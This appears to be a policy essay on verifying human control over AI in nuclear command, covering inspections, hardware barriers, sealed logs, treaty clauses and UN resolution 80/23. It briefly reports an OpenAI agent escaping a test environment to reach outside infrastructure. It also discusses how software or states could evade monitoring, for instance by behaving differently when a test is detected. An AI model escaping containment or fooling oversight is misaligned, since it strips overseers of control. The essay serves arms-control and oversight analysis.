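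Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods of history. Iraq had suspended its illegal weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Inspectors therefore never saw enough to reassure other governments, and this contributed to the invasion of 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which their spies could count, but failed to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its weaknesses. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could monitor on its own. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles did include inspections, and Coe and Vaynman attribute this to a change in how dangerous the two sides thought inspections would be.

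These cases show that governments worried about espionage, but they are weaker evidence of how often that worry prevented a deal, because a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always cite espionage as its objection.

Command software is close to the worst case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria. The trade-off is severe when the item to be limited is small, can be deployed quickly and in many places, resembles permitted equipment and is located near other secrets. They expect cyber weapons to be harder to limit than warships of similar military effect. Their theory may even be too optimistic here, because they assume that enough access would make detection certain. That is true of a warhead on a missile, but may not be true of a neural network that nobody can interpret.

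The covers that New START allowed on re-entry vehicles suggest a way to ease the conflict. They hid the vehicles' design but not their number, and the treaty limited only the number. A method for checking human control would likewise have to show that people are in control and reveal very little else.

### Procedures, switches and cables

To verify that a program cannot launch a missile on its own, an inspector only has to establish that its output cannot reach the launcher without a person's approval. The inspector does not have to understand the program, so some of the simplest methods are the most promising.

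Inspectors could start by reading the manuals, interviewing officers and counting the people on each shift. This could show that the rules give someone the authority to reject a warning and that enough people are present to check one. But it would also reveal when a post is weakest and which officers a foreign intelligence service might try to recruit. A government could evade the check by showing inspectors a manual that officers don't use, or by staffing the post with people who approve everything. Inspectors could ask how often officers had rejected the software's classification, but an answer of "never" could mean either that the officers had stopped checking or that the software had not yet made a mistake.

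Physical switches are easier to judge. American Minuteman crews must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Inspectors could test such a mechanism by confirming that no launch signal gets through until people act. The hosts could cover the rest of the panel, and the inspectors could leave tamper-evident seals, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does on stores of nuclear material. The test would prove that software could not complete a launch through that circuit on that day. It would also reveal something about the circuit, which could help a saboteur.

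The obvious way to bypass a switch is to build a second path to the missile. Perimeter's command missiles provided one, and an inspector who examined only the headquarters would have missed them. The best place for the barrier is therefore at the launcher. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers have crews on site, but a crew several kilometres away controls an American missile silo. Maintenance teams can set a safety switch inside the silo that prevents a launch until someone returns to reset it. In 1991 the United States used such switches to take 450 older missiles off alert. These switches are about as easy to verify as a barrier can be, but they make launch on warning impossible because a team would need hours to reach all the silos. A state that relies on launch on warning would have to accept a weaker barrier, at the crew's end of the cable to the silo.

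Engineers can also restrict what one computer can send to another. A one-way data link is a cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so nothing can travel back. Operators of nuclear power plants already use such links to protect their control systems. In a command post, a one-way link could feed sensor data to an AI system whose only output was advice on a screen. A person would have to read the advice and act on it, and the AI system could not alter the original sensor readings.

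An inspector can test a one-way link without learning what data it carries, though its position reveals a little about the network. Showing that no other connection exists is much harder. A second cable or a small radio transmitter would defeat the arrangement, and searching the whole building for one would expose much else to the inspectors. The arrangement would also fail if an officer typed the adviser's recommendation into the next system without reading it.

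Kimball proposes technical talks on "firebreaks", automatic blocks in command systems that would stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation. Inspectors could check a firebreak made of switches and cables, but one made of software would be as hard to verify as the software it restrained. He also wants independent audits. An auditor from the same country could see secrets that foreign inspectors would not be allowed to see, but rival countries would have to trust the auditor.

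### Exercises and logs

None of these methods can show whether the operator is exercising judgement. Observed exercises come closest, because foreign officers could watch a drill in which the organisers introduce a false alarm and see whether the crew looks for independent evidence and rejects the alarm. The drill would test whether the crew has the time, information and freedom to refuse that make human control effective.

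It would also reveal how fast the crew responds and what evidence convinces it, which would help an attacker. An artificial scenario would hide some of this but make the result less informative. The hosts could choose their best crew, or the software could behave differently when it detected a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had engine software that detected the pattern of a laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. It was in about 11 million cars by the time American regulators exposed it in 2015, after researchers who measured emissions on ordinary roads had become suspicious. The equivalent of a road test for a nuclear command would be to watch a real alert, which no state is likely to allow.

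Sealed logs would record real events without revealing them at the time. A computer could record each warning, the software's assessment, the officer's decision and the time of each. It would calculate a hash for each entry, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. Each entry would include the hash of the one before, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. Each day, the state would give its rival only the latest hash. Random data added to the entries would prevent the rival from working out their contents by guessing. Years later, or after an incident, the state could open selected entries, and the rival could check that they matched the hashes it had received.

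A log of this kind could prove that nobody had rewritten the record. It might also reveal a gradual erosion of human control, such as officers spending ten seconds on each alert when they used to spend three minutes. But the seal protects only what enters the log, so a state could feed it false entries from the start or run a second system that kept no log. Opening an entry would also disclose what the sensors detected that day, so a government might refuse to open the entries that mattered most.

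### Attestation and mathematical proof

Attestation, already used in commercial computers, checks which software a computer is running. When the computer starts, a protected chip calculates the hash of the program and signs it with a secret key. An inspector compares the signed hash with the hash of an approved version. If they match and the chip is sound, the machine has loaded exactly that version.

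The hash reveals almost nothing about the program, but someone has to approve the original version, which for warning software would mean showing it to a rival. Without that approval, attestation can show only that the software has not changed since the last visit. Both sides would also have to trust the chip. China would be unlikely to allow an American chip in a command post, and the United States would have little reason to trust a Chinese one. Even with a trustworthy chip, a state could run different software on another computer.

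Some researchers want hardware that enforces rules as well as reporting on them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is mainly about devices that would monitor and restrict AI chips in data centres, but it suggests that engineers might adapt them to military systems such as drones. It leaves open whether arms control commitments can be turned into rules that a machine can check. For nuclear command, that seems to depend on the commitment. A device could check that no message leaves for the launch network without two valid signatures, but it could not check whether the two people who signed had time to think. Generals would also worry that an enemy might learn to trigger the device during a war and block their computers.

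Of the possible verification methods, cryptographic proofs could in principle reveal the least secret information. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement about secret data is true without disclosing the data. A state might prove that every order in a sealed log carried two officers' signatures without revealing the orders. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed applying this idea to arms control, to confirm that a warhead matched a reference warhead without recording anything about its design. However, a signature proves only that someone or something used the key, and a government could give the keys to a computer. A proof about one log also doesn't cover systems outside it. Proving what a large neural network did takes far more computing than running it.

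Switches, one-way links, tamper-evident seals, hash-linked logs and attestation are already used for other purposes, but there is no public record of one state using any of them to verify another's nuclear command. Enforcement hardware for military AI and zero-knowledge proofs about launch orders have been proposed but not built.

Research on verifying broader AI agreements has produced mixed findings. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) find that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but argue that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often take their place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, finds that it is largely unclear how to combine methods so that they cover one another's weaknesses without creating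 new ones. The first work covers AI development, and the second covers large-scale development and deployment. A large data centre uses a lot of power and is hard to hide, and a company can let inspectors into it without endangering national survival. An assessment model, however, might run on a few servers in a bunker, where a government would be especially unwilling to offer access in place of better technology.

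### How much could a few visits find?

Suppose a country has 40 command sites and secretly alters one of them so that a machine can act without its officers. Inspectors visit 4 sites a year, chosen at random. If they visit the altered site, they recognise the change half the time. These numbers are invented, and the calculation is

yearly chance of detection = (sites visited ÷ total sites) × (chance of recognising the change).

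With four visits, the chance of detection is 4/40 × 1/2, or 5%. Nine visits give about 11%, roughly the rate that would deter a patient state in the illustration of the detection threshold. New START's 18 visits would give 22.5%. Visiting all 40 sites would give only 50%, because inspectors would still miss half of such changes.

If the country altered eight sites instead of one, the chance of finding at least one altered site in four visits would be about 35%. A country that needs only one automatic command post has no reason to take that risk by altering more sites.

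Better methods could replace some visits. If attestation or a good test of the switches raised the chance of recognition from 50% to 90%, five visits would achieve the same 11% as nine. Because transparency conflicts with security, a government might accept five foreign visits a year to its command posts but refuse nine.

The calculation leaves out several possibilities. If the altered site is not on the declared list, inspectors who visit only declared sites will never find it. If the country installs the change only during a crisis, a yearly figure means very little. Inspectors can also make false accusations. If they mistakenly report a change on 2% of their visits to unaltered sites, they have about a 17% chance of making at least one false accusation in nine visits to a fully compliant country. That is higher than their chance of catching a real violation in a country that is cheating.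 Coe and Vaynman's model allows for missed violations but not for false accusations. This simplification is reasonable for counting warheads but much less safe for software, because an unexplained file could be a hidden launch program or a routine update.

### From most to least checkable

The table ranks possible commitments by how well an outsider could check them. The ranking assumes some inspection, though no nuclear-armed state has offered to let inspectors into its command posts. The order is a judgement based on the strengths and weaknesses of the methods of checking, and neighbouring rows could swap places for a particular country.

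| Commitment | What inspectors could check | Main way to evade the check |
|---|---|---|
| People must act by hand before any weapon can launch | Switches and circuits at the launcher or crew post | A second, hidden launch path |
| No AI system can send messages to the launch network | Cables and one-way links | An undeclared connection |
| Warning and command posts keep a minimum number of officers | Shifts, manuals, exercises | Officers who approve everything |
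| No software can authorise a launch, even in a crisis | Attested programs, sealed logs | Installing it after the inspectors leave |
| Separate systems interpret satellite and radar data | Both programs and the data behind them | The same model under two names |
| People draft the options that leaders see | Working records, interviews | Drafting with AI and removing the traces |
| AI has only a limited role in intelligence assessment | Very little | Ordinary use of office software |

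A launch barrier is the easiest measure to verify because inspectors can see and test it while the rest of the system stays covered. A ban on connections is slightly harder to verify, since inspectors can test a cable they know about but cannot easily prove that there are no others. Staffing ranks in the middle because inspectors can count officers on a single visit, but would need exercises or years of logs to judge whether the officers are really checking anything.

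Other commitments concern what software does, which states have stronger reasons to hide. To check that two programs interpret sensor data independently, an inspector would have to examine both programs and perhaps their training data, because two models trained on the same examples may make the same mistakes. A government could show the software and data to a close ally, but probably not to the country whose missiles the software is meant to detect.

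Intelligence assessment comes last because there is no single place to inspect. An analyst at any of the agencies, commands or contractors that contribute to a president's briefing could use a language model to translate an intercepted message or summarise a long file. A government that tried to limit this would struggle to tell whether its own staff were complying, and a foreign inspector would have far less access.

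## What would a binding treaty have to say?

A government can accept a legal duty even if no inspector will check that it complies. The United States and the Soviet Union did so in 1971, when they signed an agreement on preventing accidental nuclear war. That agreement is the closest precedent for a treaty on human control.

### The agreement of 1971

The agreement grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the two governments were negotiating limits on missiles. Both feared accidental war, so the delegations set up one working group on sharing information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the Washington-Moscow hotline. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) gives this history along with the agreement's text.

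Under Article 1, each side undertakes "to maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary," its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each must immediately notify the other of any of these events if it could create a risk of nuclear war: an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, the detection of unidentified objects by its warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems. Each must also give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction. The agreement provides for consultations but not inspections.

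The words "as it deems necessary" leave each government to judge its own safeguards, so it is hard to imagine what would have breached Article 1. The duties to notify are specific enough to break, and the two governments seem to have taken them lightly. After the training-tape alarm of 1979, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter complaining about an incident that American newspapers had already reported. Nothing public suggests that Moscow told Washington about Petrov's alarm in 1983. A false alarm in a warning system is very close to what the agreement was for, though lawyers could argue that neither case required a notice, because there was no real missile and each side soon knew it.

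Nobody can show that the 1971 agreement prevented an accident. Its main achievement was probably to lead to better arrangements. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, an office in each capital for exchanging notices, and in 1988 they agreed to announce launches of long-range ballistic missiles. Both agreements, reproduced by the United Nations and Russian Life (2009), reaffirm the 1971 obligations. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep giving the launch notices.

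### Calls for a treaty

Recent proposals differ mainly in how much of the decision chain they would cover. GC REAIM, an expert commission launched by the Dutch foreign ministry, published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The report called for a legally binding instrument to keep "the decision to authorize the use of nuclear weapons" under human control, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025). The Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, urged UN members to sign such an agreement, as WORLD's *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes* (2025) reported.

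In July 2026 more than 200 Nobel laureates, AI researchers, nuclear experts and religious leaders met near Rome. Their Rome Declaration seeks a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command, control and launch systems (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). A treaty that used the word "reckless" would have to explain what careful integration would look like.

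Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, was more specific in a speech to the same assembly, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). He proposed that nuclear-armed states commit to human control through coordinated action or a binding agreement. Under his proposal, algorithms that assist early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, and no AI would select targets for nuclear war plans or re-rank them during a war.

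In September 2026, two participants in a long-running American-Chinese dialogue on AI, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, proposed limits on attacks against nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises their proposals. Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Jiang proposed banning AI from attacking these systems on its own. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

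Melissa Parke, who leads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argued before most of these proposals appeared that rules of this kind "will never be enough" and that all states should join the treaty banning nuclear weapons (Parke, 2023). A treaty on human control would not stop a leader from starting a nuclear war on purpose. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the ban, and the risk of an accidental war remains in the meantime.

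### Three possible scopes

| Scope | Sample rule | Clearly forbidden | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | No nuclear weapon may launch unless a person who knows the situation at the time has ordered it | A sensor trigger that fires missiles after detecting explosions | A nuclear-armed underwater drone that officers release and that then waits at sea |
| Review | People must check every warning, assessment and option before it reaches the leader, and every order before it reaches the forces | Software that sends an attack assessment and a recommendation straight to the leader | A language model that summarises the intelligence reports the checkers read |
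| Attack | No AI system may attack another party's NC3 unless a person has approved that attack | A program that chooses a warning network as its target and disables it | A defensive program that automatically strikes back at an intruder's server |

The launch rule is the shortest and the easiest for states to accept. It would ban the automatic trigger that Surikov said he had designed, but not Perimeter's reserve post, where an officer had to act. The rule is harder to apply to weapons that keep moving after a person has released them. Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, for example, could take days to reach a coast. It resembles a slow missile if it follows a fixed course to a target that someone chose, but if it waits for a signal that its own software interprets, no person has ordered the final attack.

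The review rule would do more good than the launch rule because it addresses the errors that the Patriot crews and the cadets made, but it is much harder to draft. Requiring people to check "every" output would ban the automatic alerts that states already use, while requiring them to check only "critical" outputs would be as vague as the 2022 pledge. The review rule would also bring much of ordinary military intelligence into a nuclear treaty. Kimball's ban on AI for target selection would be a clearer rule for that one step, because the treaty wouldn't have to define how carefully an officer must check a list.

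The attack rule protects the other side's decision chain. An attack on a warning system could leave its owner with minutes to decide whether a nuclear strike was coming. Sisson's version still permits an attack that a person has approved. That makes it easier for governments to accept but less useful to the victim, who can't tell whether a person gave the order. A stronger rule would ban all attacks on NC3, but it would probably fail because of entanglement. In a conventional war, armed forces want to be able to disable enemy networks that also serve nuclear forces.

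The attack rule should cover physical attacks as well as cyber operations. Kimball writes that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during the 2025 war with Pakistan, using autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting. India has denied striking a nuclear site. Whether or not it did, the belief that a drone had hit one could start the same chain of events.

### Drafting the clauses

If the treaty applied to "nuclear weapon states", it would exclude four of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, because the NPT reserves that term for the other five. Applying it to "states possessing nuclear weapons" would require Israel to say whether it has them. The simplest solution is to begin each prohibition with "no party shall", so that any state could join without declaring what it has.

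The launch rule should cover any machine, whatever technique it uses. Surikov's sensor trigger needed no machine learning, so a treaty against launches by "AI" might leave it legal. A review rule needs a narrower definition, perhaps models that derive their behaviour from data, because computers have merged sensor feeds for decades. A government could try to escape that definition by describing a model as ordinary software. The parties could reduce this problem by attaching an agreed list of example systems.

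The treaty also needs to define the prohibited act carefully. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, a president would approve responses in peacetime and a machine would carry them out later, so a government could claim that a human had authorised the launch. The treaty should require a person to make the decision to launch after the event that prompts the launch. It should forbid building and testing an automatic mode as well as using one, since a government could leave the mode switched off until a crisis. It should also state that it applies in wartime, because governments sometimes argue that a war suspends their treaties.

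The positive duties would commit each state to keep people in a position to refuse. Nikita Gryazin's minimum, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), is that leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it. The drafters should leave out "as it deems necessary", because that wording would make the duty as hard to break as Article 1 was. In the speech, Kimball suggests that states report regularly to a standing group of governmental experts, which would at least make officials write down what they had done.

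A binding treaty would also have to make states control companies. Gryazin cites a recent breach in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and gained access to outside infrastructure. The breach did not show that such an agent could enter a nuclear network. But international law does not normally hold a state responsible for everything a private company does, so if a commercial agent ever interfered with a warning system, its home government could truthfully deny attacking anyone. The treaty should require each party to prevent such interference from its territory and to warn the other side at once if it happens.

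For verification, the parties could agree from the start not to interfere with each other's satellites and leave inspections to a later protocol. A precedent for this delay is the 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. They did not agree on adequate verification until 1990, when the treaty entered into force. Before then, Washington accused Moscow of probable violations, though a 1988 study for Congress found that the seismic evidence was consistent with compliance. The treaty survived the delay, but better measurements would have prevented the accusations.

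A clause on suspected breaches should set a deadline for answering questions. The Straits Times article reports that Chinese officials would not take American calls on the military hotline during the balloon incident of February 2023. If the answer is unsatisfactory, a joint commission could examine the evidence privately before either side makes a public accusation. Under general treaty law, a serious breach by one party can entitle the other to suspend its own obligations, so a state could use its rival's automatic launch system to justify its own. To prevent this, the parties could agree that the launch rule stays in force after a breach and that the injured state may respond by other means, such as sanctions.

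The 1971 agreement allows the parties to discuss amendments but has no withdrawal clause. Most arms control treaties have one, often with three or six months' notice, which is plenty of time to install software. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has a better provision. If a state is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war ends. A similar provision would keep the rule in force when leaders are most tempted to abandon it, although no court could make them comply. The list of example systems should be easier to amend than the treaty itself, since the technology will change faster than legislatures can ratify new texts.

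### What states accepted in November 2026

The best recent evidence of what governments will sign comes from talks on conventional weapons. On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a week of negotiations in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. They gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument.

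Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed starting negotiations on rules immediately. But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision, as WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* explains. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed quick binding rules, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026).

РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, relaying reporting by the Guardian, lists Britain and France among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, and China among those that supported a new protocol or were ready to. Diplomats said Russia had deliberately dragged out the discussions, while the American delegation had looked for a text everyone could accept. The Americans mentioned that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons at their summit in Shenzhen two days earlier, but still declined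 a binding treaty.

Five of the nine nuclear-armed states thus resisted a binding text on weapons much less dangerous than nuclear ones. The comparison is imperfect, because armed forces already use autonomous functions in conventional weapons and want more of them, while hardly any government wants a machine to order a nuclear launch. A launch rule might therefore succeed where the Geneva proposal failed, but a review rule looks less likely to. RBC-Ukraine also reports that in September American and Russian delegates removed a draft's requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike. And none of the nine voted for the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

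Some observers at Geneva suggested a process outside the consensus forum, as supporters of the landmine treaty had successfully used. For nuclear command, such a process would probably produce a treaty among states that have no nuclear command systems.

### Law without full verification

Even without full verification, a treaty could do things that a pledge cannot. Negotiators would have to settle which steps "human control" covers, and each government would have to explain any later change of wording to the others. At home, a defence ministry lawyer could cite the treaty when refusing to approve a contract for an automatic launch mode, and a legislature could turn the rule into criminal or budget law. Guerra, in *Modernizing Arms Control*, argues for writing human oversight into law because current safeguards are too limited. Like the spending ban that Markey and Lieu proposed, such a law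 would constrain Washington more than Moscow or Beijing.

A clear rule also gives other states a basis for protest. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's edge, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. The United States objected for years. In September 1989 the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle the radar, and the next month its foreign minister publicly admitted that it broke the treaty. Without the rule, the United States would have had no violation to cite. But the radar was enormous and stood in the open, whereas a protest about hidden software would have to rely on a defector or an intercepted message.

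Opponents can point to a worse precedent, the secret biological weapons programme that the Soviet Union continued after joining the convention banning such weapons. They argue that an unverified treaty restricts honest governments and gives an advantage to those that cheat. The press, Congress or an unhappy contractor might well expose an American violation, while a Russian or Chinese one could stay secret for decades. One of Lin's five principles for using AI in nuclear weapons concerns the difficulty of verifying international agreements.

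How much a secret violation would matter depends on what an honest state would do differently because it trusted the treaty. Under a launch rule, the honest state would keep its submarines and its officers, so a rival would gain little advantage from a secret trigger. The one serious danger is that a planner might take the treaty as proof that the rival had no automatic system, and wrongly think it safe to kill the rival's leaders in a first strike. Governments would therefore still have to plan for the possibility of a hidden system.

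Under a review rule, an honest state could lose much more. It would accept slower assessment while a cheating rival gained minutes in a crisis, and it might never discover the cheating. An unverified treaty therefore seems worth having for the launch rule but not for a full review rule. For warning and advice, the treaty could require states to report their practices and postpone stricter limits until someone can verify compliance. The attack rule falls between the launch and review rules. A compliant state would give up some speed in cyberwar, but an attack could leave at least some evidence on the victim's own computers.

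### Ratification and the first parties

In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, and senators usually ask whether they can trust the verification. The negotiator Paul Nitze told them in 1988 that verification should let the United States detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side any benefit from it. That standard would suit the launch rule fairly well, because late detection does less harm if a secret trigger brings its owner little military benefit. A review rule would probably fail the same test.

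A president could avoid a Senate vote by concluding an executive agreement. The 1971 agreement entered into force on signature. American law requires a treaty or an act of Congress for agreements that limit the armed forces in a militarily significant way, but a president could argue that the launch rule limits nothing the United States has or wants. But an executive agreement would have less support in Congress if a later president wanted to leave it.

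Whether a treaty enters into force can also depend on how many states must ratify it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and several of them never have. The NPT had a less demanding requirement and entered into force in 1970 without China and France, which joined in 1992.

The most useful first parties to a launch rule would be the United States, Russia and China. China has resisted limits because it has just over 600 warheads, while the other two have more than 5,000 each, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'*. That objection does not apply to a launch rule, which would leave the size of every arsenal unchanged. In Shenzhen, the three governments promised to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release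 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). In a July speech, Kimball warned that talks among all five recognised nuclear weapon states could become a formula for inaction, and he preferred separate American talks with Russia and with China.

A treaty between Washington and Beijing could start with the sentence they agreed on in Lima, but it would not cover Russia, which is believed to have kept Perimeter. A matching agreement between Washington and Moscow would cover Russia without a three-sided negotiation, but Moscow and Beijing would still have no obligations to each other under either agreement.

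Britain and France could join at once, since they have already pledged more than the launch rule would require. India and Pakistan would probably have to join together, because neither would want to accept a limit on its command system unless the other did too. Waiting for North Korea would give a veto to a state whose law provides for an automatic strike.

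## What do UN resolutions and voluntary codes add?

The UN General Assembly can adopt a text by majority vote, without the consent of the states it addresses. In 2025 a group of countries without nuclear weapons used that power to raise the issue of human control over nuclear command. The assembly's resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, so states can legally ignore them. Voluntary codes are not legally binding either, but states choose whether to endorse them.

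### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), usually called resolution 80/23, has nine paragraphs of preamble and four operative ones. The first paragraph of the preamble affirms that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons gives an absolute guarantee against their use. The second recalls that a special session in 1978 called for measures to prevent nuclear war, and the third adds that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament. The fourth notes that states are using AI in more and more military applications.

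The next two paragraphs describe how AI-driven decision-making could reduce human oversight, distort what decision-makers see and leave them less time to respond, especially in the decision to launch. The sixth lists technical weaknesses, including malfunction, intrusion, automation bias and hallucination. The seventh and eighth take note of the pledge that China and the United States agreed on in Lima and the broader French and British one. The seventh also urges other states to make similar declarations. The ninth suggests that AI could help verify disarmament.

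The first operative paragraph "demands" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. This strong wording adds no legal force. The demand is broader than the Lima sentence because it covers the systems as well as the decision to use the weapons. But it does not specify which steps a person must control, and "oversight" might mean no more than an officer watching a screen.

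Paragraph 2 is the most practical. It urges nuclear weapon states to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to affirm that their AI systems will not autonomously initiate decisions on nuclear use. It also asks them to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they do this, as far as national security allows. Operationalising a principle means turning it into procedures, so a government that took the word seriously would have to explain who checks what. However, software that assesses an attack and recommends a response has arguably not initiated a decision, so Lin's fully automated chain might comply. The paragraph also addresses only "nuclear-weapon States", so the four nuclear-armed states outside the NPT can say it does not apply to them.

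Paragraph 3 calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, to be worked out in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. Paragraph 4 puts the subject on the agenda of the assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026.

### The vote

The assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) names the nine opponents: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

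The result was almost the same as in the First Committee, where the assembly's members debate disarmament. The committee had approved the draft a month earlier by 115 to 8, also with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The assembly also voted separately on two paragraphs, passing the one on technical weaknesses by 104 to 7 with 47 abstentions and paragraph 4 by 104 to 8 with 44 abstentions. The second result is more surprising, because paragraph 4 only lets the assembly discuss the subject again. Mexico, which led the drafting, had told the committee that the text created no new process and would cost nothing.

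### Why vote against a principle you profess?

Several governments explained their votes. The reasons in the table come from France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), given on behalf of France, Britain and the United States, and from two machine-made transcripts by UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) and *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

| State | Vote | Stated reason | Kind of objection |
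|---|---|---|---|
| France, United Kingdom, United States | Against | The text does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI | Wording |
| Russia | Against | The subject belongs in wider talks on strategic stability, mainly among nuclear-armed states, and nobody has agreed what AI and human control mean | Forum and definitions |
| India | Abstained | The concepts need more discussion, AI could improve nuclear command, and states should not stigmatise a technology | Wording and definitions |
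| Japan | Abstained | The text should balance risks and opportunities | Wording |
| Australia | For | More on the opportunities would have helped | Wording |
| Switzerland | For | The text is vague about human control in the nuclear field and about follow-up, and may overstate some risks | Wording |
| Egypt | For | The text gave up much of its ambition on disarmament | Disarmament language, as too weak |

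The three Western allies voted against the resolution, which demanded human control, but their three-sentence statement on it ended by repeating their own pledge of human control. That pledge still included the phrase "all actions critical to", which is missing from the American report of May 2026. The Trump administration used both wordings within about seven months, so a change of president does not explain the shorter one.

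Their complaint about the benefits of AI is accurate. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament and does not suggest that AI might improve early warning. But Australia made a similar complaint and voted in favour, so one missing sentence is unlikely to explain why the three governments opposed a principle they say they support.

Disarmament is an obvious possible reason for the three states' opposition, though none of them cited it against this text. In the same statement, they rejected several other resolutions for referring to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the ban treaty, and denied that the treaty contributes to customary international law. Resolution 80/23 does not mention the ban treaty. But the United Nations' *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the draft's first six sponsors as Austria, El Salvador,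 Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Malta and Mexico, all of which belong to the treaty. The nuclear powers may have seen a demand from these countries as a first step towards rules they would not control. If so, concessions on wording were unlikely to help. Egypt's delegate praised Mexico's consultations and its efforts to bring views closer together, and regretted that the nuclear weapon states had rejected these efforts.

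Russia has complained about undefined terms elsewhere too, but paragraph 3 asks states to develop common understandings, which would address the problem. Its objection to the forum is stronger, because only nuclear-armed states know how their command systems work, and they will not discuss the details in front of 193 delegations. But Russia has not joined any other nuclear-armed state in a statement on human control, so its preferred forum has so far produced nothing on the subject either.

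The votes on a second resolution help to separate these motives. On the same day, the assembly adopted a text on AI in the military domain generally, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel and North Korea voted against this text too, but Britain and France did not. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States warned that the general text could lead to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology, and attributes the American vote on the nuclear text to the same outlook. The United States seems to have objected to almost any international rules on AI, whereas Britain and France objected specifically to the nuclear text.

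China abstained on a resolution that quotes China's own pledge with approval, possibly because it disliked the request to publish national policies. Explaining its vote on a Japanese disarmament resolution the same week, China argued that nuclear transparency should be voluntary and suited to each country's conditions, and it objected to uniform standards. Paragraph 2 of the first resolution does leave reporting voluntary, but a state that publishes nothing would still stand out.

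### What followed the vote

Three nuclear-armed states that had declined to support the resolution soon did part of what it asked. India told the First Committee on 3 November 2025, while explaining its abstention, that humans would make decisions to use nuclear weapons. Its foreign secretary made the fuller statement at the Conference on Disarmament about three months later. Russia and the United States described human control in their reports for the 2026 NPT conference, which is surely one of the "relevant forums" in paragraph 2.

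The resolution may not have caused the reports, since NPT members submit them anyway and the American pledge dates from 2022. The link is clearer for India's statement in November, because its delegate was explaining a vote on the resolution. A government that abstains on a demand for human control can look as if it opposes human control, so it has a reason to say that it doesn't. The assembly can create that pressure with very little effort every time it votes.

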